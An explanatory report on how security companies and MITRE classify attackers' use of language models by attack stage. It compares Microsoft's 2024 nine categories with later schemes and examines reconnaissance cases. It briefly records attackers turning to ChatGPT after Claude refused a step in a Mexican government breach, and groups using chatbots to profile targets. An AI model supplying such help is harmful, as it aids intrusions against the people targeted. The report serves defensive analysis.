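# How threat intelligence classifies attackers' use of language models, stage by stage

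## How threat intelligence describes an attack

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write text and computer code on request. People who break into computer systems use them to research targets, draft deceptive emails and fix faulty scripts. Since February 2024, AI developers and security companies have published reports on this use, many of which sort it by the stage of the attack in which the model was used. Microsoft, working with OpenAI, published nine categories of LLM use that month, using vocabulary from an older field called threat intelligence.

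Threat intelligence is the collection and publication of evidence about who attacks computer systems, how and why. Security companies do much of this work, using data from their customers' machines. Governments and AI developers also publish evidence. The basic unit of analysis is the threat actor, a person or group that carries out attacks. Microsoft said in 2024 that it was tracking more than 300 threat actors, including 160 nation-state actors and 50 ransomware groups, gangs that lock a victim's data and demand payment for its return.

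### Why one group has several names

Analysts seldom know at first who is behind an attack. They start with traces, such as an internet address or a reused piece of code, group the ones that seem to belong together, and name the cluster. Each company relies on data from its own customers and products, so it defines and names its own clusters.

For example, Unit 26165 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, has several names. Microsoft calls it Forest Blizzard, while other researchers call it APT28 or Fancy Bear. APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for capable groups, often state-backed, that pursue a target for a long time. A government advisory on the Australian Cyber Security Centre website also lists the name BlueDelta. In July 2026, Google's *Updated Cyber Threat Actor Naming System* (2026) replaced APT28 with LAKE RELIC as Google's name for the group.

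The second word of such a name usually gives the group's origin or motive, as CyberScoop's *Google’s solution to hacker name confusion* explains:

| Origin or motive | Microsoft | CrowdStrike | Google, since July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | Blizzard | Bear | Relic |
| China | Typhoon | Panda | Castle |
| Iran | Sandstorm | Kitten | Ion |
| North Korea | Sleet | Chollima | Neptune |
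| Crime for profit | Tempest | Spider | Comet |

These names do not correspond exactly. Microsoft deliberately writes that Forest Blizzard "overlaps with" APT28. As Google points out, no two organisations have the same view of threats, so their clusters rarely match one for one. In June 2025 Microsoft and the security company CrowdStrike began matching their lists by hand, and CrowdStrike reported agreement on more than 80 groups. The two companies doubt that a universal standard is possible. Just Security's *Call Them What They Are* objects that defenders still lack a neutral, public naming scheme. Anyone counting cases of LLM use across several reports therefore has to check whether different names refer to the same group.

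### Tactics, techniques and the kill chain

Analysts describe an attacker's behaviour at three levels: tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines a tactic as the "why" of an action, the attacker's goal at that moment. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal. A procedure is the particular way an attacker carried out a technique in a real case.

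MITRE's *Query Public AI Services* (2026) is a catalogue entry that covers a tactic, a technique and procedures. The tactic is Reconnaissance, which means gathering information to plan an attack. The technique is asking a public AI service about a possible target's staff, business partners or technology. The procedures section records that Kimsuky, a North Korean group that overlaps with the group Microsoft calls Emerald Sleet, used LLMs to identify think tanks, government organisations and experts to target. It also records that APT42, an Iranian group, used them to look for official email addresses and research potential business partners.

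The US defence company Lockheed Martin borrowed the military term "kill chain" for a model that divides an intrusion into ordered phases. Each phase depends on the one before, so a defender who blocks any phase prevents the later ones. Many writers now use the term loosely for the stages of an attack from start to finish.

Most reports cite MITRE ATT&CK, or the MITRE framework for short, a more detailed catalogue maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE began it in 2013 to document attacks on Windows networks, for a research project on detecting intruders who had already got in. It now also covers other operating systems, cloud services, mobile devices and industrial control systems. MITRE's staff compile it mainly from public threat intelligence and incident reports, so it lags behind attackers by the time it takes someone to notice a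 technique and publish it. Unlike the phases of the kill chain, its tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include them all.

Every entry has an identifier. TA0043 is the tactic Reconnaissance, and T1682 is the technique of querying public AI services. A number after a point marks a sub-technique, which is a narrower version of a technique. For example, T1587.001 (Malware Development) is a sub-technique of T1587 (Develop Capabilities). These codes let analysts at different companies record the same behaviour under the same identifier, even if they use different names for the group behind it.

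The catalogue changes about twice a year. The current version, 20, has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in its main part, which covers business networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). There were 14 tactics until April 2026, when version 19 split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026). *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had banned. It used version 18, so its figures for Defense Evasion cover what are now two tactics.

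### A phishing attack in fifteen tactics

A few more terms appear in almost every account of an attack. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or a system that an attacker could use. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the vendor does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. The payload is the part of an attack that runs on the victim's system and does what the attacker wants. Many attacks involve a payload but no exploit, because the victim gives the attacker access. Phishing, or tricking someone with a deceptive message, often works this way.

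Suppose a criminal gang wants to extort money from a furniture manufacturer. The tactics below are the ones MITRE lists.

| Identifier | Tactic | What the gang does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TA0043 | Reconnaissance | Finds out which clerk handles the company's invoices |
| TA0042 | Resource Development | Sets up an email account in a supplier's name and obtains malware |
| TA0001 | Initial Access | Sends the clerk a false invoice, which the clerk opens |
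| TA0002 | Execution | Gets the payload to run on the clerk's computer |
| TA0003 | Persistence | Makes sure it keeps its access after a restart |
| TA0004 | Privilege Escalation | Gains an administrator's permissions |
| TA0005 | Stealth | Makes its activity look like ordinary office work |
| TA0112 | Defense Impairment | Interferes with the company's security software |
| TA0006 | Credential Access | Steals other employees' passwords |
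| TA0007 | Discovery | Learns what else is on the network |
| TA0008 | Lateral Movement | Moves from the clerk's computer to the server with the customer records |
| TA0009 | Collection | Gathers the records it wants |
| TA0011 | Command and Control | Sends instructions to the machines it has taken over |
| TA0010 | Exfiltration | Copies the records out of the company |
| TA0040 | Impact | Locks the originals and demands payment |

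Everything after Initial Access is post-compromise work. Real intrusions are less orderly than the table. Command and Control continues through most of the attack, and the gang repeats Discovery on each new machine. If the gang had bought a working password from another criminal, it could have skipped the invoice.

An attacker could have used an LLM in many of these rows without changing the table. An analyst who has only the email will file the false invoice as phishing whether or not a model wrote it. The MITRE framework now has entries for the use of a model, but an analyst can apply them only after learning that the attacker used one. This is one reason reports on LLM use needed their own categories.

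### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

The phrase "AI threats" covers both attacks that use AI against an ordinary target, such as the furniture company, and attacks on AI systems themselves. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike made this distinction when describing the attacks of 2025, as quoted in Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*.

MITRE built a companion catalogue for attacks on AI, ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems), and modelled it on the main framework. MITRE (2023) cites an early case in which an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system led to losses of more than $77 million. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) still describes the catalogue as covering attacks on AI-enabled systems. The latest phase of work added more than 45 techniques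 and sub-techniques and widened coverage of LLMs and agents, which are language models connected to tools so that they can plan and carry out several steps themselves.

An attacker who tricks a company's chatbot into revealing customer data belongs in ATLAS, and one who asks a chatbot to translate a phishing email belongs in the main ATT&CK framework. This division was less settled in February 2024, when Microsoft proposed its nine categories for "the MITRE ATT&CK® framework or MITRE ATLAS™" without saying which category should go where.

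Some cases belong in both categories. In 2024, researchers at the security company Sysdig found criminals using stolen cloud passwords to reach LLMs that other people were paying for, through a set-up that could also give other criminals access. PromptRiskDB, which reproduces ATLAS entries, lists the case as an attack on AI, but anyone who gets this access can also use the models to attack someone else.

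Access to a model, whether stolen or not, takes one of four forms, which differ in how much work the attacker still has to do.

- In a chat window, the attacker types a question, reads the answer and carries out every further step by hand.
- Through a programming interface (API), the attacker's own software sends the requests. This makes it possible to send thousands of them, or to build a model into another tool.
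- A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code can read files, write programs, run them and act on the results.
- Some developers publish their models for download, and an attacker can run one locally, on hardware under the attacker's own control.

Guru and colleagues did not find that attackers with coding agents were the most dangerous. Four in five of the banned accounts they studied had misused Claude Code, but accounts that used only chat, only the API or only coding agents had statistically indistinguishable risk scores. Their data cover only Anthropic's own services, not models that attackers run themselves.

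### What the evidence can show

A model provider's logs are the most direct source of evidence. The provider's staff can study what the attacker asked for and what the model returned, whether the attacker used chat, the API or a coding agent, but they usually cannot see what happened next. Guru and colleagues describe this problem for cases where an actor builds working malware with Claude but there is no evidence that anyone deployed it. A provider also has no record of requests to a rival's model or to one that the attacker runs locally.

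The findings also depend on which accounts the investigators examine. For the 2024 findings, Microsoft gave OpenAI details of internet infrastructure it had already tied to known groups, and OpenAI looked for misuse of its platform. The two companies reported no particularly novel attack techniques, but their finding covers only groups they were already following and one developer's models. Guru and colleagues instead kept the banned accounts with enough detail to map onto the MITRE framework, and this selection may well favour busier accounts.

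Incident responders, who investigate and contain break-ins, have nearly the opposite view. They can often reconstruct what the intruder did inside the network and what damage followed. But if the intruder consulted a chatbot from a computer somewhere else, the victim's systems hold no record of the conversation. In its entry on querying AI services, MITRE acknowledges that much of this activity happens where the target can't see it, and suggests that defenders concentrate on related stages such as Initial Access. A responder may suspect that an attacker used an LLM to write an unusually fluent email, but can't confirm it without other evidence. A count of LLM use based only on victims' records will therefore be too low.

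Analysts can take apart captured malware to work out what it would do on a victim's machine. If it contacts an LLM while it runs, they can usually find the code that does so. It is much harder to tell whether an LLM helped write the malware, because the signs are mostly stylistic and also appear in code written by humans. Analysts also learn little from a sample alone about whether the malware ever harmed anyone.

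Occasionally investigators get hold of material from the attackers' own machines. One example is a breach of Mexican government agencies that MITRE added to its framework in October 2026. According to daily.dev's summary of a Dark Reading article, the company Gambit Security found the attackers' conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, which the attackers had left unsecured. The same summary reports that the breach affected at least nine agencies and that over 195 million identities and tax records were stolen. VentureBeat reports that when Claude "hit a wall", the attackers turned to ChatGPT for advice on lateral movement. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could have reconstructed that switch from its own logs alone. However, attackers careless enough to leave such evidence unsecured may not be typical.

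Most readers want to know the uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with a model than without it. Measuring uplift requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the model, and none of these sources records that. Guru and colleagues include the model's contribution to the harm in their risk score, but they describe the score as a measure of how concerning a case is. In the false invoice example, the provider's log of the request could be identical whether the model helped the gang a little or a lot. A gang that already wrote flawless business English would save perhaps half an hour by having an LLM draft the invoice, while a gang that could not write a convincing sentence might gain a victim it would otherwise have missed.

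## The categories of LLM use and how reports divide them

On 14 February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI published separate reports on the same investigation. Microsoft profiled five threat actors that had used OpenAI's models, said their accounts had been closed, and added an appendix of nine "LLM-themed TTPs". It offered these as "a common taxonomy" for anyone who tracks malicious use of LLMs or builds defences against it.

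In November 2023, MITRE announced that it and Microsoft had extended ATLAS, the catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to cover generative AI (MITRE, 2023). That update covered weaknesses in systems that contain a model, whereas the February list covered attackers who use a working model against somebody else. Microsoft said it was working with MITRE to add the list's categories to one of the two catalogues.

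On the same day, Microsoft announced principles for handling such cases. It promised to cut off threat actors who used its AI services, warn other providers when it saw misuse of their models, exchange information with others, and tell the public what it had done. A shared vocabulary had a practical use because a company needs terms to describe misuse when it warns another provider.

The five profiles cover only the activity that Microsoft thought best represented the TTPs the industry would need to track better. This is a sensible way to illustrate a taxonomy, but the profiles can't show how common each kind of use was.

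The outside experts quoted in Bajak's (2024) Associated Press report, *Microsoft says Iran, North Korea, Russia and China are beginning to use...*, discussed the misuse itself and Microsoft's part in it but said little about the categories. Amit Yoran, chief executive of the security company Tenable, was not surprised that bad actors were using LLMs. Gary McGraw, a co-founder of the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, asked why Microsoft did not build more secure models instead of "selling defensive tools for a problem they are helping to create". Edward Amoroso, a former chief security officer of AT&T, saw no obvious immediate threat but expected LLMs to become one of the most powerful weapons that states have. Bajak also reported OpenAI's view that GPT-4 gave attackers only limited, incremental help beyond what public tools without AI already offered. That judgement was about one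 model in early 2024 and does not carry over to the models of late 2026.

### The nine categories

Microsoft gave each category a one-sentence definition. In paraphrase:

| Category | What the attacker uses the model for |
| --- | --- |
| LLM-informed reconnaissance | Gathering usable intelligence on technologies and possible vulnerabilities |
| LLM-enhanced scripting techniques | Writing or improving scripts, including for routine tasks, and getting help with web technologies |
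| LLM-aided development | Building tools and programs, including malware |
| LLM-supported social engineering | Translation and communication, probably to make contact with targets or manipulate them |
| LLM-assisted vulnerability research | Understanding and finding flaws that someone could exploit |
| LLM-optimized payload crafting | Creating and refining payloads |
| LLM-enhanced anomaly detection evasion | Making malicious activity blend in with normal behaviour or traffic |
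| LLM-directed security feature bypass | Getting around two-factor authentication, CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep out bots) or other access controls |
| LLM-advised resource development | Developing and modifying tools, and planning operations |

Microsoft did not define any difference between "enhanced", "aided" and "assisted", and nothing in the cases suggests that the words rank how much the model contributed.

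At least two of the definitions come almost word for word from the profiles. The definition of scripting repeats Microsoft's description of Emerald Sleet's requests, including identifying certain user events on a system. The definition of social engineering repeats the description of Charcoal Typhoon, a Chinese group that used LLMs for translation and communication. As a result, it does not mention phishing emails, although Emerald Sleet and the Iranian group Crimson Sandstorm both used models to draft them. An analyst could still include phishing emails because email is a form of communication, but would have to read the definition broadly.

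### What Microsoft assigned to the five groups

Forest Blizzard is the Russian group and Emerald Sleet the North Korean group whose various names were given earlier. Microsoft links Crimson Sandstorm to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and describes Charcoal Typhoon and Salmon Typhoon as affiliated with the Chinese state. It gave each group two to four labels for its use of LLMs.

| Label in the profiles | Forest Blizzard | Emerald Sleet | Crimson Sandstorm | Charcoal Typhoon | Salmon Typhoon | Also in the appendix? |
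| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scripting | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reconnaissance | Yes | Yes | | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Social engineering | | Yes | Yes | Yes | | Yes |
| Operational command techniques | | | | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vulnerability research | | Yes | | | | Yes |
| Anomaly detection evasion | | | Yes | | | Yes |
| Technical translation and explanation | | | | | Yes | No |

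That makes 17 labels, which reflect the variety of each group's requests rather than the volume. The two Chinese groups have eight of them, yet Bajak described the misuse as chiefly Iranian and North Korean, with Russia and China less involved. A label also does not mean that the model helped. Under scripting, Microsoft recorded that Salmon Typhoon used LLMs to find and fix coding errors, but that the model refused its requests for potentially malicious code.

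Microsoft called the appendix "a full list" that included the TTPs from its investigations, but the list omits two labels used in the profiles. One of them, technical translation, covered Salmon Typhoon's translation of computing terms and technical papers. The closest appendix category is social engineering, which includes translation but assumes there is a person to manipulate.

The loss of "operational command techniques" matters more. Microsoft used this label for Charcoal Typhoon's interest in advanced commands and deeper system access, which it considered typical of post-compromise behaviour. Without it, none of the nine categories covers moving through a victim's network, or collecting and stealing data. An analyst would have to label such a case as scripting or evasion, or leave it out.

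Conversely, four of the nine categories have no case in the profiles: development, payload crafting, security feature bypass and resource development. Microsoft acknowledged that it had drawn on "other potential misuse of AI" as well as its findings, but did not say which categories came from which source. It probably based five categories on uses it had seen and added the other four to cover uses that might follow.

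That reading is probably too simple, because some activity in the profiles also fits the empty categories. Charcoal Typhoon used LLMs to help develop tools, Crimson Sandstorm asked for help with .NET, a Microsoft platform for building software, and Salmon Typhoon's refused requests were for code. Microsoft classified the coding help it recorded for all three groups as scripting. Much of that help could have gone under development, and the tool-building also met Microsoft's definition of resource development, so those two categories may be empty only because of how Microsoft classified its cases.

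Payload crafting and security feature bypass are more likely to have been included in anticipation of later use. The closest example of a bypass in the profiles is Crimson Sandstorm's interest in disabling antivirus software, which Microsoft counted as evasion. More than two years later, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a clearer case, a zero-day exploit for bypassing two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that criminals had used an AI model to help find the flaw and build the exploit. An entry without a case in 2024 may therefore have been a reasonable guess, but it should not count as evidence of what attackers were doing at the time.

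### Stages, tasks and purposes

The nine categories mix stages of an attack, kinds of task and purposes. Reconnaissance and resource development are stages, and MITRE has tactics with both names. Scripting and development are kinds of task that an attacker may need at any stage. Evasion and security feature bypass are purposes. A single request has a stage, a task and a purpose, so it can correctly belong to three categories.

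Microsoft's profiles put two requests for help with files in different categories. Crimson Sandstorm wanted help deleting files in a directory after an application had closed, which Microsoft filed under evasion. Forest Blizzard wanted help with file manipulation, among other basic tasks, which Microsoft filed under scripting. The two requests may have looked much alike in the logs, but Microsoft's analysts apparently inferred a purpose for the first and classified the second by its visible task.

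Some categories also contain others. MITRE lists Malware Development under the tactic Resource Development, so Microsoft's "development" falls inside MITRE's "resource development". Help with malware that hides from antivirus software could count as development, resource development, payload crafting and evasion at once.

This affects any count of the labels. If an analyst assigns every label that fits, there will be more labels than cases, and broad task categories will be the most common. If each case gets only one label, the totals depend on which label takes priority. Microsoft published no rule for this. Scripting appears in all five profiles, which is evidence that all five groups wanted help with code, but one would also expect the broadest category on the list to appear that often.

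Mixing tasks with attack stages does have an advantage. A model provider can usually recognise a request for a script, but it often can't tell whether the attacker is still preparing or already inside a network. Task categories let its analysts record what they know instead of guessing at a stage, as a scheme with only stages would force them to do. The mixture becomes misleading when a reader treats "scripting", which is a task, and "reconnaissance", which is a stage, as neighbouring steps in an attack.

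### Three other ways to divide the same activity

In March 2026, Microsoft itself switched to categories that follow the attack lifecycle, from reconnaissance through resource development, social engineering and initial access to activity after a break-in. Scripting is no longer a category. Debugging now falls under malware development, and adapting scripts to a victim's systems falls under persistence and privilege escalation.

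Some category names changed meaning between the 2024 and 2026 schemes. Resource development covered tools and planning in 2024, but by 2026 it mainly meant infrastructure, such as lookalike web domains and the servers that control compromised machines. Research into ways past security software, which would probably have counted as evasion in 2024, is now part of reconnaissance. The 2026 scheme uses "persistence" twice, once for keeping access to a compromised system and once for North Korean IT workers who use AI to keep jobs they obtained under false identities. It also covers face-swapping and voice-changing software as well as LLMs.

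The new arrangement fills the gap left by operational commands with seven headings for work after a break-in: discovery, lateral movement, persistence, privilege escalation, collection, exfiltration and impact. Microsoft gives examples from particular North Korean groups under the earlier stages, but names no group under any of these seven. The seven headings may well summarise real observations, but a reader can't tell how many there were or whether each heading had one. The 2024 appendix had much the same problem.

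Google Threat Intelligence Group divides the subject more cleanly at first, separating AI as a tool from AI as a target. Its May 2026 headings for AI as a tool are vulnerability discovery and exploit development, obfuscation, attack orchestration, research and reconnaissance, information operations (covert propaganda campaigns), and ways of getting cheap or anonymous access to models. These headings seem to follow what Google found most notable, and they mix purposes with stages much as Microsoft's did in 2024. But they also cover propaganda and access to models, which the nine categories leave out. Propaganda need not involve breaking into anything, and an attacker who registers model accounts in bulk has not yet done anything to a victim.

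Google also maps its cases to identifiers in both MITRE catalogues. Its table for the main framework has 13 entries, six of them under Resource Development. The two tables overlap, so adding them together would count some behaviour twice. For example, the automated registration of model accounts appears in both. Google also uses ATLAS for PROMPTSPY, Android malware that queries Google's Gemini model while it runs, although the malware targets the phone's owner rather than an AI system.

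Guru and colleagues used the MITRE framework instead of creating their own categories. They summarised what each banned account had done, extracted the TTPs from the summary, and matched these to the framework. This produced 13,873 observations across 482 techniques and sub-techniques. Every observation fitted the framework, which is partly to be expected because they were already looking for the kinds of behaviour it describes when they extracted the TTPs. Their classification is still much more detailed than Microsoft's, with a median of 16 techniques per account compared with at most four labels per profile.

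A direct mapping does not record how much the model contributed to the activity. The identifier for Malware Development is the same whether Claude wrote a whole program or corrected one line. Guru and colleagues account for this difference only in their risk score, so the technique counts do not show it.

| | Microsoft, 2024 | Microsoft, 2026 | Google, 2026 | Guru and colleagues, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
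| Main principle | Mixture of stage, task and purpose | Attack lifecycle | Tool or target, then notable themes | MITRE tactics and techniques |
| Help with scripts | Separate category | Spread over malware development and later stages | Troubleshooting is part of research and lifecycle support | Custom scripts count towards Develop Capabilities |
| Work after a break-in | No general category among the nine | Seven headings | Partly under attack orchestration | Separate tactics, such as Discovery and Lateral Movement |

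The difference in labels in the scripts row affects how serious the same activity looks. Help with a custom script counts as a "basic scripting task" in one publication and as part of capability development in another. The account holders in the two studies may also have asked for different things, but readers couldn't tell that from the labels alone.

### One set of questions in every scheme

Emerald Sleet's questions to LLMs about a publicly known flaw are a good test of the categories because the same questions are labeled differently. The group asked about publicly reported vulnerabilities, including "Follina", a flaw in a Microsoft diagnostic tool that had a public identifier from 2022. Neither Microsoft post describes an attack that used the answers.

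| Scheme | Where the questions go |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft, February 2024 | Vulnerability research |
| Microsoft, March 2026 | Reconnaissance, under "Vulnerability and exploit research" |
| MITRE, version 18 | Reconnaissance, under Search Open Technical Databases (T1596) |
| Google's headings, May 2026 | Vulnerability discovery and exploit development |
| Google's mapping to the MITRE framework | Resource Development, under Obtain Capabilities: Vulnerabilities (T1588.006) |

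Google's report covers later activity, so the last two rows classify this case the way Google classified similar ones. Google puts the use of AI to research targeted systems' known vulnerabilities under Resource Development.

Each choice is defensible, because the questions were about a vulnerability, the group probably asked them before an attack, and it might have turned what it learned into something it could use. MITRE's choice is the hardest to defend, given how it defines the technique. *Search Open Technical Databases* (2020) describes searching such databases for information about victims, and gives internet domain registrations as an example. A general question about a flaw in Windows software is not about any particular victim, and a chatbot is not quite a database.

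MITRE and Google thus use the same framework but assign different tactics. With a shared catalogue, analysts use the same names for tactics, but they still have to decide whether to classify a use by what the attacker asked the model, when they asked it, or why.

Microsoft was not consistent within its 2024 post either. Charcoal Typhoon also researched vulnerabilities, along with technologies and platforms, but Microsoft called this reconnaissance because it looked like preliminary information-gathering. The appendix allows either label, since its definition of reconnaissance mentions potential vulnerabilities. Classifying by subject would have put two groups under vulnerability research, while classifying by stage, as Microsoft did in 2026, would have put none there. A reader comparing the main headings of the two Microsoft publications could conclude that vulnerability research had disappeared,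 when Microsoft had only moved the case to a different category.

Microsoft also changed how it described the case. In 2024, it wrote that Emerald Sleet wanted to understand public vulnerabilities better. In 2026, it cited the same case as an example of a broader claim that threat actors use LLMs to research such flaws and identify ways to exploit them more efficiently than they could manually. The group may have done that, but Microsoft did not report it in 2024, and the 2026 post includes no measurement of efficiency.

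### What MITRE did with the proposal

MITRE responded to Microsoft's post in just under ten weeks but did not adopt the list. Version 15 of MITRE's framework, released on 23 April 2024, added one sub-technique for attackers' use of AI, T1588.007 ("Obtain Capabilities: Artificial Intelligence"), under Resource Development. Blake Strom of Microsoft Threat Intelligence is among the contributors to version 15, but MITRE credits people for the release as a whole, so it is unclear whether he worked on this entry.

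The new entry's description includes much of the 2024 list. MITRE says AI tools can help with reconnaissance, basic scripts, social engineering and "even developing payloads". The first three were the most common labels in Microsoft's profiles. Payload crafting was one of the four categories with no case in those profiles, though MITRE cites OpenAI's February 2024 report for the use of AI to improve malicious scripts and payloads.

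MITRE probably chose one entry over nine because its framework already had techniques for phishing, malware development and hiding malicious code. An AI version of each would have duplicated them, and analysts would often have lacked the evidence to choose between the two versions. With a single entry for obtaining AI, they can record the existing technique and add the AI entry when they have evidence for it.

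But this left MITRE's staff without an obvious category for attackers who only asked a chatbot questions, and they spread the 2024 cases over older reconnaissance techniques. MITRE's *Kimsuky (G0094)*, a data file for version 18, divides Emerald Sleet's LLM research among three of them: one for gathering information about victim organisations, one for searching open websites, and a third, called Search Open Technical Databases, for the questions about vulnerabilities.

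MITRE's categories fit Forest Blizzard's use of LLMs less well. *Gather Victim Org Information* (2020) is meant for details such as a victim's departments and its employees' roles, but MITRE also used it for the group's questions about satellite capabilities. MITRE listed the group's use of LLMs for scripting under Search Open Technical Databases, although writing a script is not a search.

Since March 2026, MITRE has had a better category for Emerald Sleet's search for think tanks and experts in T1682, the technique for querying public AI services, but it does not list the group's questions about vulnerabilities there. In May 2026, MITRE still listed Emerald Sleet's use of LLMs to research potential targets under an older technique, Gather Victim Org Information.

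The sub-technique from 2024 has become broader than its title suggests. MITRE defines it as obtaining access to AI tools, but several of its examples concern what attackers did with them, such as generating a script for attacks in Poland in 2025 that used data-destroying malware (wipers). The examples include none of the uses that Microsoft described in 2024. Forest Blizzard appears, under the name APT28, but for later malware that can query an LLM. A researcher who looked up only T1588.007 would therefore miss every case behind the proposal that preceded it.

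MITRE is still adding to this part of the framework, and version 20 (October 2026) included further "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques". Guru and colleagues had reported in June that the framework had no identifiers for attacks that a model directs largely by itself, and that Anthropic was discussing with MITRE how to cover them.

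## Reconnaissance

Microsoft applied the label "LLM-informed reconnaissance" to four of the five groups it profiled in 2024, for requests that had little in common. One group asked about radar and another about experts on North Korea. The same post describes reconnaissance, the gathering of information to plan an attack, in two ways. The main text mentions learning about potential victims' industries, locations and relationships, while the appendix refers to technologies and possible vulnerabilities. Salmon Typhoon's questions about "domestic concerns" fit neither description, but Microsoft still classified them as reconnaissance.

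The label covers at least three activities, which the gang attacking the furniture manufacturer can illustrate:

- Background study means learning about a subject with no particular victim in view. The gang might read up on how furniture makers usually pay their suppliers.
- Target research means finding out about particular people or organisations, such as which clerk handles this company's invoices.
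- Technical mapping means finding out what computers, software and online services the target has, and which of them an outsider can reach.

Attackers can do background study and target research using only public sources, without contacting the victim's systems. Technical mapping usually involves sending traffic to those systems, although public records contain some of the same information.

### Where the published cases fall

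| Who asked | What they wanted to know | Kind of reconnaissance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forest Blizzard (Russia) | Satellite communication protocols and radar imaging | Background study |
| Salmon Typhoon (China) | Intelligence agencies, notable individuals, other threat actors | Mostly background study |
| Emerald Sleet (North Korea) | Think tanks, government bodies and experts on North Korea | Target research |
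| UNC2970 (North Korea) | Security and defence companies, their technical jobs and salaries | Target research |
| Temp.HEX (China) | Particular individuals, and separatist organisations in various countries | Target research |
| UNC6418 (origin unknown) | Email addresses and account credentials | Target research |
| Unnamed actors | Organisation charts and outside partners of large companies | Target research |
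| An unnamed actor | The exact computer that one person used | Between target research and technical mapping |
| APT31 (China) | Weaknesses in specific US-based targets | Technical mapping |

Forest Blizzard's questions are the least connected to a specific victim. Microsoft thought they might relate to conventional military operations in Ukraine, and named no satellite operator as a target. The group belongs to Russian military intelligence, so the questions may have been intelligence work rather than reconnaissance for a cyberattack.

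Microsoft compared Salmon Typhoon's queries to the use of a search engine for public research. It thought that throughout 2023 the group was testing whether LLMs were a good source of information on sensitive subjects, but it didn't report what the group concluded.

Emerald Sleet's question was much closer to an attack, though it sounds just as general. In 2023 the group was impersonating universities and non-governmental organisations to get experts to reply with their views on policy towards North Korea, so a list of experts was nearly a list of people to target.

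None of these 2024 cases shows an attack that followed from the model's answers. Google Threat Intelligence Group began to document that link in February 2026, in its report on the last quarter of 2025. UNC6418 (Google gives "UNC" numbers to clusters of activity it has not fully identified) used Gemini to look for credentials and email addresses. Shortly afterwards, Google saw it target all of those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

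The evidence on Temp.HEX is weaker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that the group, also known as Mustang Panda and Twill Typhoon, used Gemini and other AI tools to compile details on individuals, including some in Pakistan. Google saw no direct targeting as a result, but the group soon added similar targets in Pakistan to its campaign. The group may have chosen those targets before looking them up, in which case the model helped it prepare but didn't help it choose them.

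In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described actors who asked language models for detailed hierarchies of departments, especially finance, internal security and human resources. Google expects such hierarchies to help attackers write better phishing messages to people with administrator rights or access to sensitive data. Another actor wanted the exact make and model of a high-value target's computer, and asked for photographs of the person using it. Google says such research often comes before an exploit made for one machine. It describes the request as an attempt and doesn't say whether the language model gave a useful answer.

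Some groups have kept up this research for well over a year. In January 2025 Google reported Iranian research on defence organisations and experts, foreign governments and individual dissidents, according to Iran International. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Abuse Gemini AI Tool* reported that APT42 accounted for more than 30% of the Gemini use by Iranian state-backed groups. In September 2026 the group was still using models to gather intelligence from open sources, now alongside building infrastructure for attacks, according to Kahan (2026) in the Israeli outlet ynet. Target research need not lead to an intrusion, because a government that wants to find or intimidate a dissident may need only the profile.

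### A question anyone might ask

Whether a prompt counts as reconnaissance depends on the asker's purpose, which doesn't appear in the text. If a student asks a chatbot which think tanks work on North Korea's nuclear programme, it isn't reconnaissance, but the same question from a member of Emerald Sleet is, because the group wants the names in order to deceive the people who work there. An analyst has to infer the purpose from who is asking and what that group usually does.

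Google's February report describes two cases in which reconnaissance resembled legitimate work. UNC2970, which usually poses as a corporate recruiter, asked Gemini about technical job roles and salaries at defence and security companies. A real recruiter or job-seeker would ask the same things, and Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that the activity "blurs the distinction between routine professional research and malicious reconnaissance". APT31 had Gemini analyse possible weaknesses in specific US-based targets and draw up testing plans. Companies hire security consultants to do the same work, so Google again described a blurred line, between this activity and a routine security assessment.

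In November 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group had made the same point about a Chinese-linked group's requests for technical help with exploiting systems, which it said would be benign from someone with a legitimate reason to ask. The problem therefore isn't limited to general-knowledge questions.

Knowing who is behind an account can also mislead analysts, because anything a known hacking group asks can look like preparation for an attack. Some of Salmon Typhoon's questions may have been ordinary political research or curiosity about a new product. Analysts need to know who asked a common question to classify it, but a later attack on the people named in the answer, as in the UNC6418 case, is much better evidence of purpose.

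The text of a request is stronger evidence of reconnaissance the more closely the request concerns a particular victim. Few ordinary users want a stranger's login details, or photographs that show which laptop the stranger owns. Such a request shows that the user has a target, though a stalker or a private investigator might make it too.

### What follows for detection

A filter that checks only the text of a question will do badly at finding background study and most target research. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about experts on North Korea in a year, and ten of them work for a hacking group. A filter that flagged all ten and only 1% of everyone else would still flag about 10,000 innocent people, so roughly one alert in a thousand would be correct. A real filter would do worse, because the ten questions would read like all the others.

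In 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI instead started from known groups' infrastructure. This approach can find harmless-looking questions that no filter would catch, but it could miss the same questions from a new group, or from a known group using infrastructure that nobody has linked to it.

A provider can also look at everything an account has done. Emerald Sleet asked about experts and known software flaws, and drafted messages probably meant for phishing. A policy researcher might do one of these things, but an account that does all of them deserves a closer look. Attackers make this review harder when they spread their requests over many accounts, such as the automatically registered ones Google described in May.

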